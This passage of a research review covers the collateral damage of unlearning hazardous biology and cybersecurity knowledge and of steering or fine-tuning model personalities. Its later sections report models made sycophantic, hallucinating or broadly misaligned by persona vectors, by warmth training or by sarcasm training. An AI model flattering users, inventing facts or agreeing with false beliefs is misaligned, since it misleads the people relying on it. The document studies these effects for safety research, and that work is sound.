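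Their one check of the proxy used 122 biology questions that experts had flagged as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that removing the middle level also removes more sensitive knowledge, but it doesn't help determine whether the middle level includes too much.

The early version of the paper tested a method called CUT, a close relative of RMU. CUT does not use a random direction. It computes one by subtracting the model's activations on "You are an expert at" a topic from those on "You are a novice at" it, then pushes activations on forget text that way. The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest:

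| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The small drop in the overall MMLU score hid a large one in the subjects closest to the unlearning target. Zephyr-7B's college biology score held up, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so even a 30-point fall there would lower an equally weighted average by only about half a point.

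Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, which was WikiText. They had also built retain sets specific to biology and cybersecurity, but found that CUT worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, since similar text could teach the model what it had just unlearned. They suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved virologists the original. Exactly where the line is drawn between knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep would then matter less, but someone would have to decide who qualifies as a virologist.

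### Questions that differ only in their purpose

More recent work tries to separate hazardous from ordinary uses of the same idea. *ConceptGuard* (2026) pairs hazardous questions with harmless ones about the same dual-use concept, a capability that people can use for good or harm. A good repair should make a model unhelpful on the hazardous questions and leave it helpful on the harmless ones. A language model chooses the concepts and is told to skip any topic where even asking is risky, so its instructions already decide part of what counts as hazardous. LLM judges then score the answers. After the team refined the scoring, the judges' agreement with two human annotators averaged 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

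Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses the harmless half of each pair as something to protect. The method collects a model's activations on harmless questions, finds the directions V that account for most of them, and multiplies every update by

P = I − VVᵀ

AlphaEdit uses the same kind of projection to protect general facts. Here the protected sample comes from right beside the target.

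In one set of experiments, Ronchetti applied this with gradient ascent on cybersecurity passages and got very different results from two models:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B, before and after | Granite-4.2-3B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests answered | 22.5% → 3.9% | 78.0% → 66.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% → 100% | 99.6% → 99.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 49.3% → 48.0% | 38.4% → 28.1% |
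| MMLU | 73.9% → 72.9% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen became much more likely to refuse, but its knowledge barely changed. Granite lost most of its above-chance knowledge of hazardous cybersecurity, and its general-knowledge score fell by 20 points. Ronchetti acknowledges that hazardous-knowledge and general-knowledge scores moved together across the models tested. Protecting more directions restored some of Granite's MMLU score, to 43.3%, but its hazardous-knowledge score also rose again, to 33.3%.

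The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no loss of competence in harmless uses. That claim relies on the second row of the table, which measures only how often the model answered instead of refusing. A model that answered every harmless question with nonsense would score 100%. Granite's MMLU result suggests that many of its answers got worse.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking hazardous biology knowledge in a model instead of removing it. It argues that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword filters nor cutting out representations will separate them. Its method trains the model on the same question both to refuse and to predict the hazardous answer. This should spare the neighboring biology, and the paper reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than unlearning achieved. But anyone who gets past the refusal can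 still reach the hazardous knowledge.

### Training a model to keep biology apart

If the problem is that dangerous and ordinary knowledge share weights, a developer could try to keep them apart from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used selective gradient masking to do this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

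1. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved parameters change.
2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
3. All remaining articles train the whole model as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The labels can be imperfect because, once the reserved parameters specialize in biology, an unlabeled biology passage mostly updates those parameters anyway. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the target, a smaller model saw 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish and learned about as much Spanish from them as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training.

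Shilov and colleagues compared their method with the obvious alternative, filtering the training data. A weak filter dropped only biology articles, and a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method removed more biology knowledge than either filter. On the other three subjects, the final model trained with their method did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It had apparently learned some medicine from the medical articles without absorbing as much of the biology in them.

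The removal was also fairly durable. When the researchers trained the models on biology again, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps to match a model that had learned biology normally, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. Masking required about 5% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

These results all come from very small models, which were too weak for an exam like WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. A developer also has to choose the target before training begins, so the method can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

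### Testing whether entanglement causes the damage

Researchers had long suspected that unlearning is harder when the examples to be forgotten are entangled with the rest. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They measured entanglement as the spread of examples within each set divided by the distance between the two sets. All the algorithms they tried did worse on more entangled forget sets. But they varied entanglement by choosing different images to forget, and those images may have been harder to forget for other reasons.

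Wybitul and colleagues varied the model while keeping the forget set and the algorithms fixed. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, again with biology as the target. One model was trained without selective gradient masking, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. The researchers used masking only to vary how separate biology was from everything else in the model, and did not delete the reserved parameters afterwards.

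To check that this had worked, they compared the models' final-layer activations on 1,024 examples from each subject area. On all three measures they used, biology moved further from the other topics as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. As a control, they measured the separation between articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment and articles on unrelated topics, which masking should not have pulled apart. These two groups also drifted apart, but three to four times less. The team suspects this is because medical and chemical articles contain a good deal of unlabeled biology.

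They then ran three unlearning methods on every model without using any information about how it had been trained. The first was a form of gradient ascent with a retain term that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third was RMU. To compare the models at the same amount of forgetting, the researchers measured how much prediction error on other text had risen when the error on biology had risen by 0.4.

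| Method | Damage to unrelated topics in the most separated models | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

Both columns compare the models that used masking for at least 60% of training with the one that never used it. The pattern had an exception under RMU, where the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU also did far less damage than the other methods in every model, which may be why no pattern was visible for the neighboring subjects. No method had text on those subjects in its retain set, and the subjects were the harder case throughout.

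This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's structure affects how much unlearning damages it. Wybitul and colleagues note that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may change other properties too. For example, masking concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of parameters, so the separated models also stored that knowledge in fewer places. Lee and colleagues found that telling an algorithm where knowledge is stored made little difference, which counts somewhat against location as the explanation, but they did not test models whose knowledge was this concentrated. Wybitul and colleagues also had only one trained model at each level of masking, and the five repeats of each experiment varied the unlearning, not the original training.

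Entanglement also affects how well a model forgets the target itself. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the people and things in them were connected. Before unlearning, models did better on the more connected questions. One unlearning method, which retrains the model to give generic continuations, reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it. After gradient ascent with a retain term, models did worse on the more connected questions. Well-connected facts can therefore be harder or easier to remove, depending on the algorithm.

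### Mapping the damage by distance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted passages from WikiText into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning one set, they measured how many times larger the model's perplexity had become on that set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

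Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on other text on the same topic and 2.42-fold on text on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three algorithms tested, but the size of the damage varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set 12.85-fold, while NPO and UNDIAL never raised it more than 1.65-fold on either model. The study ran gradient ascent without a retain term, so nothing in the objective limited the damage.

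A rise in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that a model can no longer answer questions. Su and colleagues checked this for gradient ascent on Llama, using multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| The same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The loss on other topics was nearly as large as the loss on the same topic, so distance from the target seems to have protected answers less than you would expect from the perplexity figures. A developer who tested only the topics closest to the target would have missed much of the harm.

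Running an unlearning algorithm just to find out that it does too much damage is expensive, so Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage beforehand. They defined it as

ρ = log(perplexity increase on the tested text) / log(perplexity increase on the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means the tested text was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. The average increases on Llama above correspond to roughly 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for other topics. The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict ρ from 80 features of the two collections of text, such as their length, variety and similarity. The most useful single feature was the distance between the two collections' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and the damage was smaller when that distance was larger.

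How well this works is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage for UNDIAL on both models, but elsewhere it gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, apparently from the same kind of test. Even a correlation of 0.59 would help in deciding which forget sets to examine first. The method can't estimate whether a given loss is acceptable, and the team presents it as a way to screen forget sets before full testing.

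### Choosing what to retain

Unlearning damages the target's neighbors most, so it seems sensible to fill the retain set with neighbors, but there are several kinds. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) distinguishes examples directly connected to the target from examples that are merely related. If the target is Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, Petrarch is related but not directly connected. A third kind shares only the form of the question with the target. Earlier work cited in the paper found that unlearning affected this kind most, probably because the algorithm learns to fail on a style of question as well as on its subject.

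*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) built a dataset, SUITE, that covers all of these. Its retain questions range from the target itself to distant topics, and some resemble the forget questions only in wording or sentence structure. The paper made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the *Challenger* disaster, using an older dataset that tests retention on the same examples used in training. The model seemed to forget and retain well on that dataset's test, but testing with SUITE showed that it had forgotten far too much. Training with SUITE's broader examples improved results for every method except RMU.

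A retain example's similarity to the forget set appears to matter more than how typical it is of the retain data as a whole. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compared examples chosen each way. The typical examples preserved general ability but did little to help the algorithm distinguish the target from similar material. The examples that resembled the forget set worked better, and a mixture of the two fell in between.

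Adding more passages to a retain set helps little if they are the wrong kind of text. *RA²* (2026) cut a retain set of WikiText passages from 500 to 25 and repeated them so that the model saw the same amount of text. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25. With the smaller set, one measure of knowledge adjacent to the target rose from 41.8% to 51.8%, while another fell from 56.3% to 48.4%. Evidently, 25 encyclopedia passages were enough to protect general knowledge, but even 500 did not reliably protect knowledge adjacent to the target.

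These results seem to contradict the advice in the WMDP paper, where unrelated retain text worked better. The exceptions, CUT and RMU, both push activations on forget text in one direction and hold activations on retain text in place. If a virology textbook and a paper on dangerous viruses produce nearly the same activations at the chosen layer, these two goals conflict. An algorithm that works on the probability of particular words can more easily treat the two texts differently. This explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it. Developers would do well to try both kinds of retain set with the algorithm they plan to use.

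### Erasing a horse from an image model

Image generators have the same problem, and it is visible in their pictures. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods of making Stable Diffusion v1.4 forget how to draw dogs, bears, horses, cats or castles. One set of written prompts named the target, a second only hinted at it, and a third asked for similar things. For horses, a hint might be a jockey at a racetrack, and a similar thing might be a donkey. A classifier identified what was in each picture.

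| Method | Named target successfully erased | Hinted target still drawn | Ability to draw similar things, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | not compared here | 76.4% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method erased more than 90% of its targets while keeping more than 80% of the model's ability to draw similar things. TRUST, which was designed to limit collateral damage, had one of the better balances between the two. STEREO erased named targets most thoroughly, but it also removed most of the model's ability to draw things like them. It kept 70.8% of the ability to draw unrelated things, so the damage was concentrated on concepts close to the target.

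Wang and colleagues also estimated how entangled each target was. Their coefficient κ is the share of the target's region in the model's activations that similar concepts also occupy. It was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. After STEREO erased castles, the model kept 32.0% of its ability to draw similar buildings, but after it erased dogs, the model kept only 1.8% of its ability to draw things like puppies and labradors. Perhaps removing dogs should remove labradors too, but losing donkeys when the target is horses is more clearly damage. After STEREO erased horses, the model kept only 14.7% of its ability to draw similar concepts.

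The paper proves a lower limit on this damage:

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, γ is the average change in the model's activations on prompts about other things, and L measures how quickly a picture's content can change as activations change. If κ is above zero, no method can bring both ε and γ to zero. For complete erasure, the limit is 3.3 times higher for dogs than for castles, and the shift STEREO actually caused in neighboring concepts was 3.4 times larger for dogs.

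The proof assumes that erasing horses requires moving every activation in the horse region at one particular layer, so a donkey prompt that lands in the same region has to move too. But the researchers acknowledge that the activations at that layer do not completely determine the picture. A method that used other information in the model to tell horses from donkeys might avoid some of the damage. The estimate of κ for castles also varied, from 0.27 in this model to 0.72 in a newer one. When the researchers added five more targets with four of the methods, the average ability to draw similar things fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. They tested only objects, so it is unclear whether artistic styles or dangerous content behave the same way.

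### Poor algorithms or shared knowledge

Much of the damage comes from crude algorithms. In *PreUnlearn*, switching from gradient ascent to NPO or UNDIAL removed most of the increase in perplexity, though it also produced less forgetting. When Wybitul and colleagues compared methods at equal forgetting, RMU damaged unrelated topics about a hundredth as much as weight divergence did. Someone could reasonably object that crude algorithms are therefore the main cause, and that a better method may avoid overlap that looks unavoidable today.

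The damage also varies when the algorithm stays the same, so the algorithm can't fully explain it. Gradient ascent did about a quarter as much harm in a model that kept biology separate, and STEREO did far more harm when it erased dogs than when it erased castles. RMU's low damage is also less impressive than it looks, because a model can relearn the target so quickly afterwards. Some of the least damaging methods may do little harm because they remove little of the target.

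Both sides can be right, since the algorithm and the model's structure each affect the result. The experiments on language models have not shown that every future algorithm must cause some minimum amount of damage, but they give developers a reason to measure overlap before choosing a target and to consider a narrower target if the overlap is large.

Even a perfect unlearning algorithm would remove some knowledge of related subjects. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained without any biology articles was worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics than one trained on everything, although its training data included all the articles on those subjects. Retraining from scratch without the biology articles would cause the same loss, because a model learns part of its medicine from biology.

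## What else changes when a trait is steered

A model's traits overlap, so steering one can change others. Steering a chatbot to be briefer, for example, may also make it give fewer examples and volunteer less advice. The size of these side effects depends on the trait, how strongly the developer steers it, and whether the steering happens during training or while the model is running.

### From a one-sentence description to a direction

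Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a trait such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts).

1. A developer supplies the trait's name and a short description of it.
2. The software generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite.
3. The model answers both kinds of prompt, and the software computes a contrast direction from the answers. This direction is the persona vector.

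Adding the sycophancy vector made both models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, flatter their users, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information. Each vector comes from a description of the trait, so nobody has to pick examples by hand, but the description still determines, for example, whether ordinary politeness counts as sycophancy.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on data that produced bad traits. One dataset contained only math problems with wrong answers, yet models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

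One remedy is to subtract the vector whenever the finished model runs. This reversed the change in character but lowered the model's MMLU score, probably because the subtraction applies to all of the model's input and output, including exam questions unrelated to evil.

The other remedy, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose training on the wrong answers would otherwise change the weights so that they shift activations by 3 units along the evil direction. If the developer adds those 3 units during training, the weights don't have to change to produce the shift, and the trait largely disappears when the developer stops adding them. The offset is less exact in real training, but the finished model runs without steering. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine and reports little or no loss on MMLU.

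In a preliminary check, the same researchers fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector. They used a strength that had fully prevented the evil trait when the training data contained mistakes.

| Model | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 72.3 |

In this one small check, steering avoided a loss that fine-tuning alone would have caused. Steering also did not stop the model from learning medicine, since the rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% in both fine-tuned versions.

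### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

To find side effects that an exam would miss, Ong and colleagues built a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behavior they steered and a column for each behavior they measured. They measured all 67 behaviors in each of three models and could reliably steer between 47 and 52 of them. For each one, they gave the model 96 prompts at five steering strengths and collected four replies each time. The prompts ranged from angry complaints to broken code, because a behavior such as empathy has little chance to appear in a reply about sorting a list. Each entry in the matrix is a slope:

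M_ij = average change in the score for behavior j per unit of push on behavior i

The whole exercise took about 128,000 replies per model. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested were coupled, meaning that steering one behavior reliably changed the other. A typical coupling moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's four-point scale across the full range of strengths. That is a modest change, but random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Some couplings were much larger, as these from the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, show:

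| Behavior steered | Behavior measured | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Initiative | −0.90 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

The number of other behaviors that change varies widely depending on which behavior is steered. Steering initiative in this model changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

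A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Pushes that made replies more elaborate also led the model to show more initiative, give more examples, build up explanations step by step, and write in a less punchy and minimal style. Pushes toward terseness had the opposite effect.

Reply length explained at most 19% of the variation, so a judge's preference for longer replies does not account for most of it. Overlap among the 67 scoring rubrics is probably not the main cause either, because the largest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance when the same judge scored ordinary, unsteered replies. Steering therefore seems to tie together behaviors that vary much more independently in normal use. Roughly half the couplings remained largely unchanged after the researchers subtracted the elaboration pattern, so elaboration does not explain all of them.

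The scores should be read with some caution. A second LLM judge from a different developer mostly agreed with the first. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ranking matched the judge's well for only four: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and using analogies. Initiative, which appears in several of the largest effects, was not one of the four.

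### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Steering toward one behavior can increase a second, even when steering toward the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behavior affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs in this way. Developers usually predict side effects from the cosine between two directions, assuming that steering along one will also move a behavior whose direction is similar. Cosine can't predict these opposite effects because it is the same whichever behavior is steered.

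The cosine cannot represent such a pair, because swapping the two directions leaves it unchanged:

cos(v_thorough, v_uncertain) = cos(v_uncertain, v_thorough)

Suppose that steering thoroughness raises disclosure by 0.3 and steering disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.2 (both figures are invented). A forecast based only on similarity must give the same number for both effects, so any nonzero number has the wrong sign for one of them. The forecast with the smallest squared error is +0.05, which is much smaller in size than either effect. The same problem affects any other measure that ignores which behavior the developer steers.

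The asymmetry may arise because a thorough answer covers more ground, including what nobody has established, whereas a model steered to admit uncertainty may stop once it has done so. The study did not test this explanation.

Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviors, and the best of several variants explained 23%. The best variant also differed between models, so a developer would have to take the measurements that the forecast was supposed to replace in order to choose it. Similarity to a model's refusal direction was no better at predicting whether steering would change refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that an intervention is safe.

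Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviors differently. The steered behavior i has a direction v_i, which specifies the push. The measured behavior j has a probe r_j, which detects that behavior a few layers later. Between them is a matrix W, fitted to ordinary replies, which estimates how activations change from the earlier layer to the later one:

forecast_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

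A two-dimensional example shows how this permits opposite signs. Let the direction and probe for thoroughness both be (1, 0), and those for disclosing uncertainty both be (0, 1). Suppose W maps (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) to (−0.3, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then raises disclosure by 0.5, while steering toward disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.3. The cosine of the original directions is 0, so a developer who relied on it would expect no side effect.

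The forecast needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Raw cosine did almost as well on its own top tenth, with 66% to 75% correct, a difference small enough to be chance. This is consistent with the argument about symmetry, which applies only to the minority of pairs with opposite signs. The new forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of an untried direction, where its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. It was less useful for predicting size, because some behaviors respond strongly to almost any steering, and a list of those behaviors identified the largest effects more accurately. A developer can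 use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a similar conclusion about cosine across four models and seven behaviors. The rank correlation between cosine and side effects was 0.29 with signs included and 0.04 when only their sizes were compared.

### Steering compared with asking

The natural alternative to steering a model is to ask it to behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, which compares 23 methods of changing behavior on two Gemma 2 models. One of its 15 metrics scores how clearly a reply expresses the requested concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects in areas such as fluency, mathematics, truthfulness and social bias. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it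 depends on the training examples.

The researchers put the eleven side effects on a common scale and averaged them. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also having larger side effects on average. A-PSR, which adjusts the push from token to token, scored higher than prompting on an older benchmark that measures only the concept, fluency and relevance. On the larger Gemma model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 0.12 on SteerScope's combined scale.

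Changing the language of the prompt could make the damage worse without weakening the intended effect. These figures are for the smaller model, and the losses are in how well replies addressed the user's request, also scored from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain in English | Concept gain in four other languages | Relevance loss in English | Relevance loss in four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
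| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering direction from a written description. Its effect survived in Chinese and Spanish, but the loss of relevance doubled. A developer who checked only whether the effect survived would miss this problem.

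Some weak pushes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the push removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that the directions contain other meaningful content, since the effect of a random disturbance should not depend on the sign of the push.

SteerScope's main result depends partly on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. Some steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities, so a developer who cared mainly about one of those abilities might choose steering instead. The benchmark also tests how well a method adds a concept to a reply, but repairing a model often means removing something. A prompt that tells a chatbot not to flatter may not work as well as one that tells it to mention a topic.

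Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2026) found a starker trade-off with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to sparse features. They tested 14 traits on two Llama models as the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. An LLM judge scored the traits and the coherence of the reasoning out of 5.

| Measure | 8B, prompt | 8B, Auto Steer | 70B, prompt | 70B, Auto Steer |
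|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested trait | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.2% | 46.3% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting, because replies without the required answer tag counted as wrong. The loss also varied widely by trait. On the smaller model, accuracy stayed at about 61% when Auto Steer made replies concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but fell to 32.2% for humorous replies and to 24.7%, about the rate expected from guessing, for educational ones. An educational manner should hardly prevent a model from answering exam questions, and prompting for these traits did far less harm, so the damage seems to come mostly from the way Auto Steer changes activations.

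**Settings that kept abilities intact.** Raj asked how strong a push can be if the developer limits the damage in advance. For each behavior, the method chooses a layer and then tries several strengths a, checking each against three tests of knowledge and common sense. It accepts a strength only if

min over the three tests of L(a) ≥ −ε

where L(a) is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval) and ε is the permitted loss. Among the accepted strengths, which include zero, it picks the one that changes the behavior most. Raj then fixed this setting and tested it on new questions. A setting held up if the behavior still changed and all three abilities stayed within the limit.

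Four models, seven behaviors and two directions of push gave 56 combinations:

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a nonzero push | Settings that held up | Share of nonzero pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a 1-point limit, only 9 of the 56 combinations gave a usable setting, though some of the failures may reflect uncertainty from a finite test rather than a real loss. A 3-point limit made most combinations usable, and relaxing it further helped little. Across nonzero settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by 12.4 points on average. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on behavior.

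These results are much better than Auto Steer's, probably because Raj lowered the strength until the tests passed and accepted smaller changes in behavior. But this did little to protect abilities outside the three tests. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on school mathematics, which was not one of the three, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

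Raj chose the steering settings using multiple-choice answers, and those settings did not always work when the models wrote freely. On a scale from 0 to 4, average sycophancy moved in the intended direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering against it and 2.77 when steering toward it. Average hallucination was 1.86 without steering, and steering in either direction raised it to about 2.08. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results to steer against hallucination could have increased it.

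### Training a model to be warm or sarcastic

Fine-tuning for a personality has the same kind of side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

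The paper's abstract gives increases in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average on plain questions was 7.43. It was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
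| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The usual tests would have missed most of this. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics barely changed, except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU in the smallest model. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the kind of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' extra mistakes. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Prompting the original models to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

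A developer who wants to reduce flattery has the opposite problem. Ibrahim and colleagues show that adding warmth increases false agreement, but reducing false agreement may not make a model cold, because the effects in the cross-effect matrix are asymmetric. The cold models' accuracy suggests that a less warm model need not make more mistakes, but it doesn't show how such a model would treat a grieving user.

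*Side Effects of Character Training* applies the idea of a cross-effect matrix to fine-tuning. Its models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on 11 "constitutions", each a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing a character such as loving, humorous, sarcastic or misaligned. Models then act as judges. Each judge reads two replies to a moral dilemma and picks the one that better fits a given constitution. The choices produce a score like a chess rating:

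score = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t)

where N is the number of models and t is a model's share of the judges' trust. A gain of 140 points means that this share has grown about 2.2-fold.

Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by 156 points on average. The sarcastic model also gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model gained 52 points on sarcasm. Training on any character other than goodness, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score, perhaps because the original model had already been trained to be helpful and harmless and had little room to improve.

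When the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in a prompt instead, the link with misalignment was no longer apparent. The judges treated the prompted replies as an obvious performance, full of irony and mock enthusiasm, whereas the trained model's replies had a quieter hostility that fitted the misalignment criteria. Some of the judges were models trained to be misaligned, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make the misalignment scores less reliable.

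A character's effect may also depend on the model trained on it. *Context Awareness* took models trained on the same 11 characters and fine-tuned them again on data known to cause broad misalignment. Every character, including sarcasm, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned replies on Qwen2.5-7B, but sarcasm greatly increased it on Llama 3.1 8B.

The Qwen results are compatible with the higher misalignment score in the other study, because a sarcastic Qwen can be more misaligned than the original model and still be less affected by harmful training than a Qwen with no character training. A commenter replying below *Context Awareness* noted that Llama's worst answers were repetitive sneering, while Qwen's were often not very sarcastic and looked more like a change of values.

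### One behavior under two names, or two with a shared cause

Some couplings are hardly side effects. The judge in the 67-behavior study scored minimal answers by whether the model kept to what the user had asked, and initiative by whether it volunteered more. These scores come close to measuring the same behavior from opposite ends, so lower initiative is part of the intended effect of a push toward minimal answers.

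If many of the coupled behaviors were opposites by definition, many of the couplings would come from the list of names. To check this, Ong and colleagues found pairs of behaviors that almost never scored high together in ordinary replies. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the couplings and almost exactly the same share of all pairs, so opposites by definition were no more likely than other pairs to be coupled.

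If two names describe one behavior, their scores should also move together whichever one the developer steers. Thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty fail this test, because whether one raises or lowers the other depends on which one the developer steers. Sarcasm and misalignment fail a similar test, since training linked them and prompting did not. That may be because the word "sarcasm" covered both playful irony and real contempt.

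When two distinct behaviors do move together, their shared cause could be in several places:

- **The training text.** People often soften or hide the truth to be kind, and human raters may reward warm answers over correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest both as reasons why warmth brings mistakes.
- **The contrasting examples.** A direction can pick up an unintended difference between the two sets of examples, as Buchan's direction for agreement did.
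- **The later layers.** The model may turn a push on one behavior into a change in another after the developer has applied it, as W does in the two-dimensional example.

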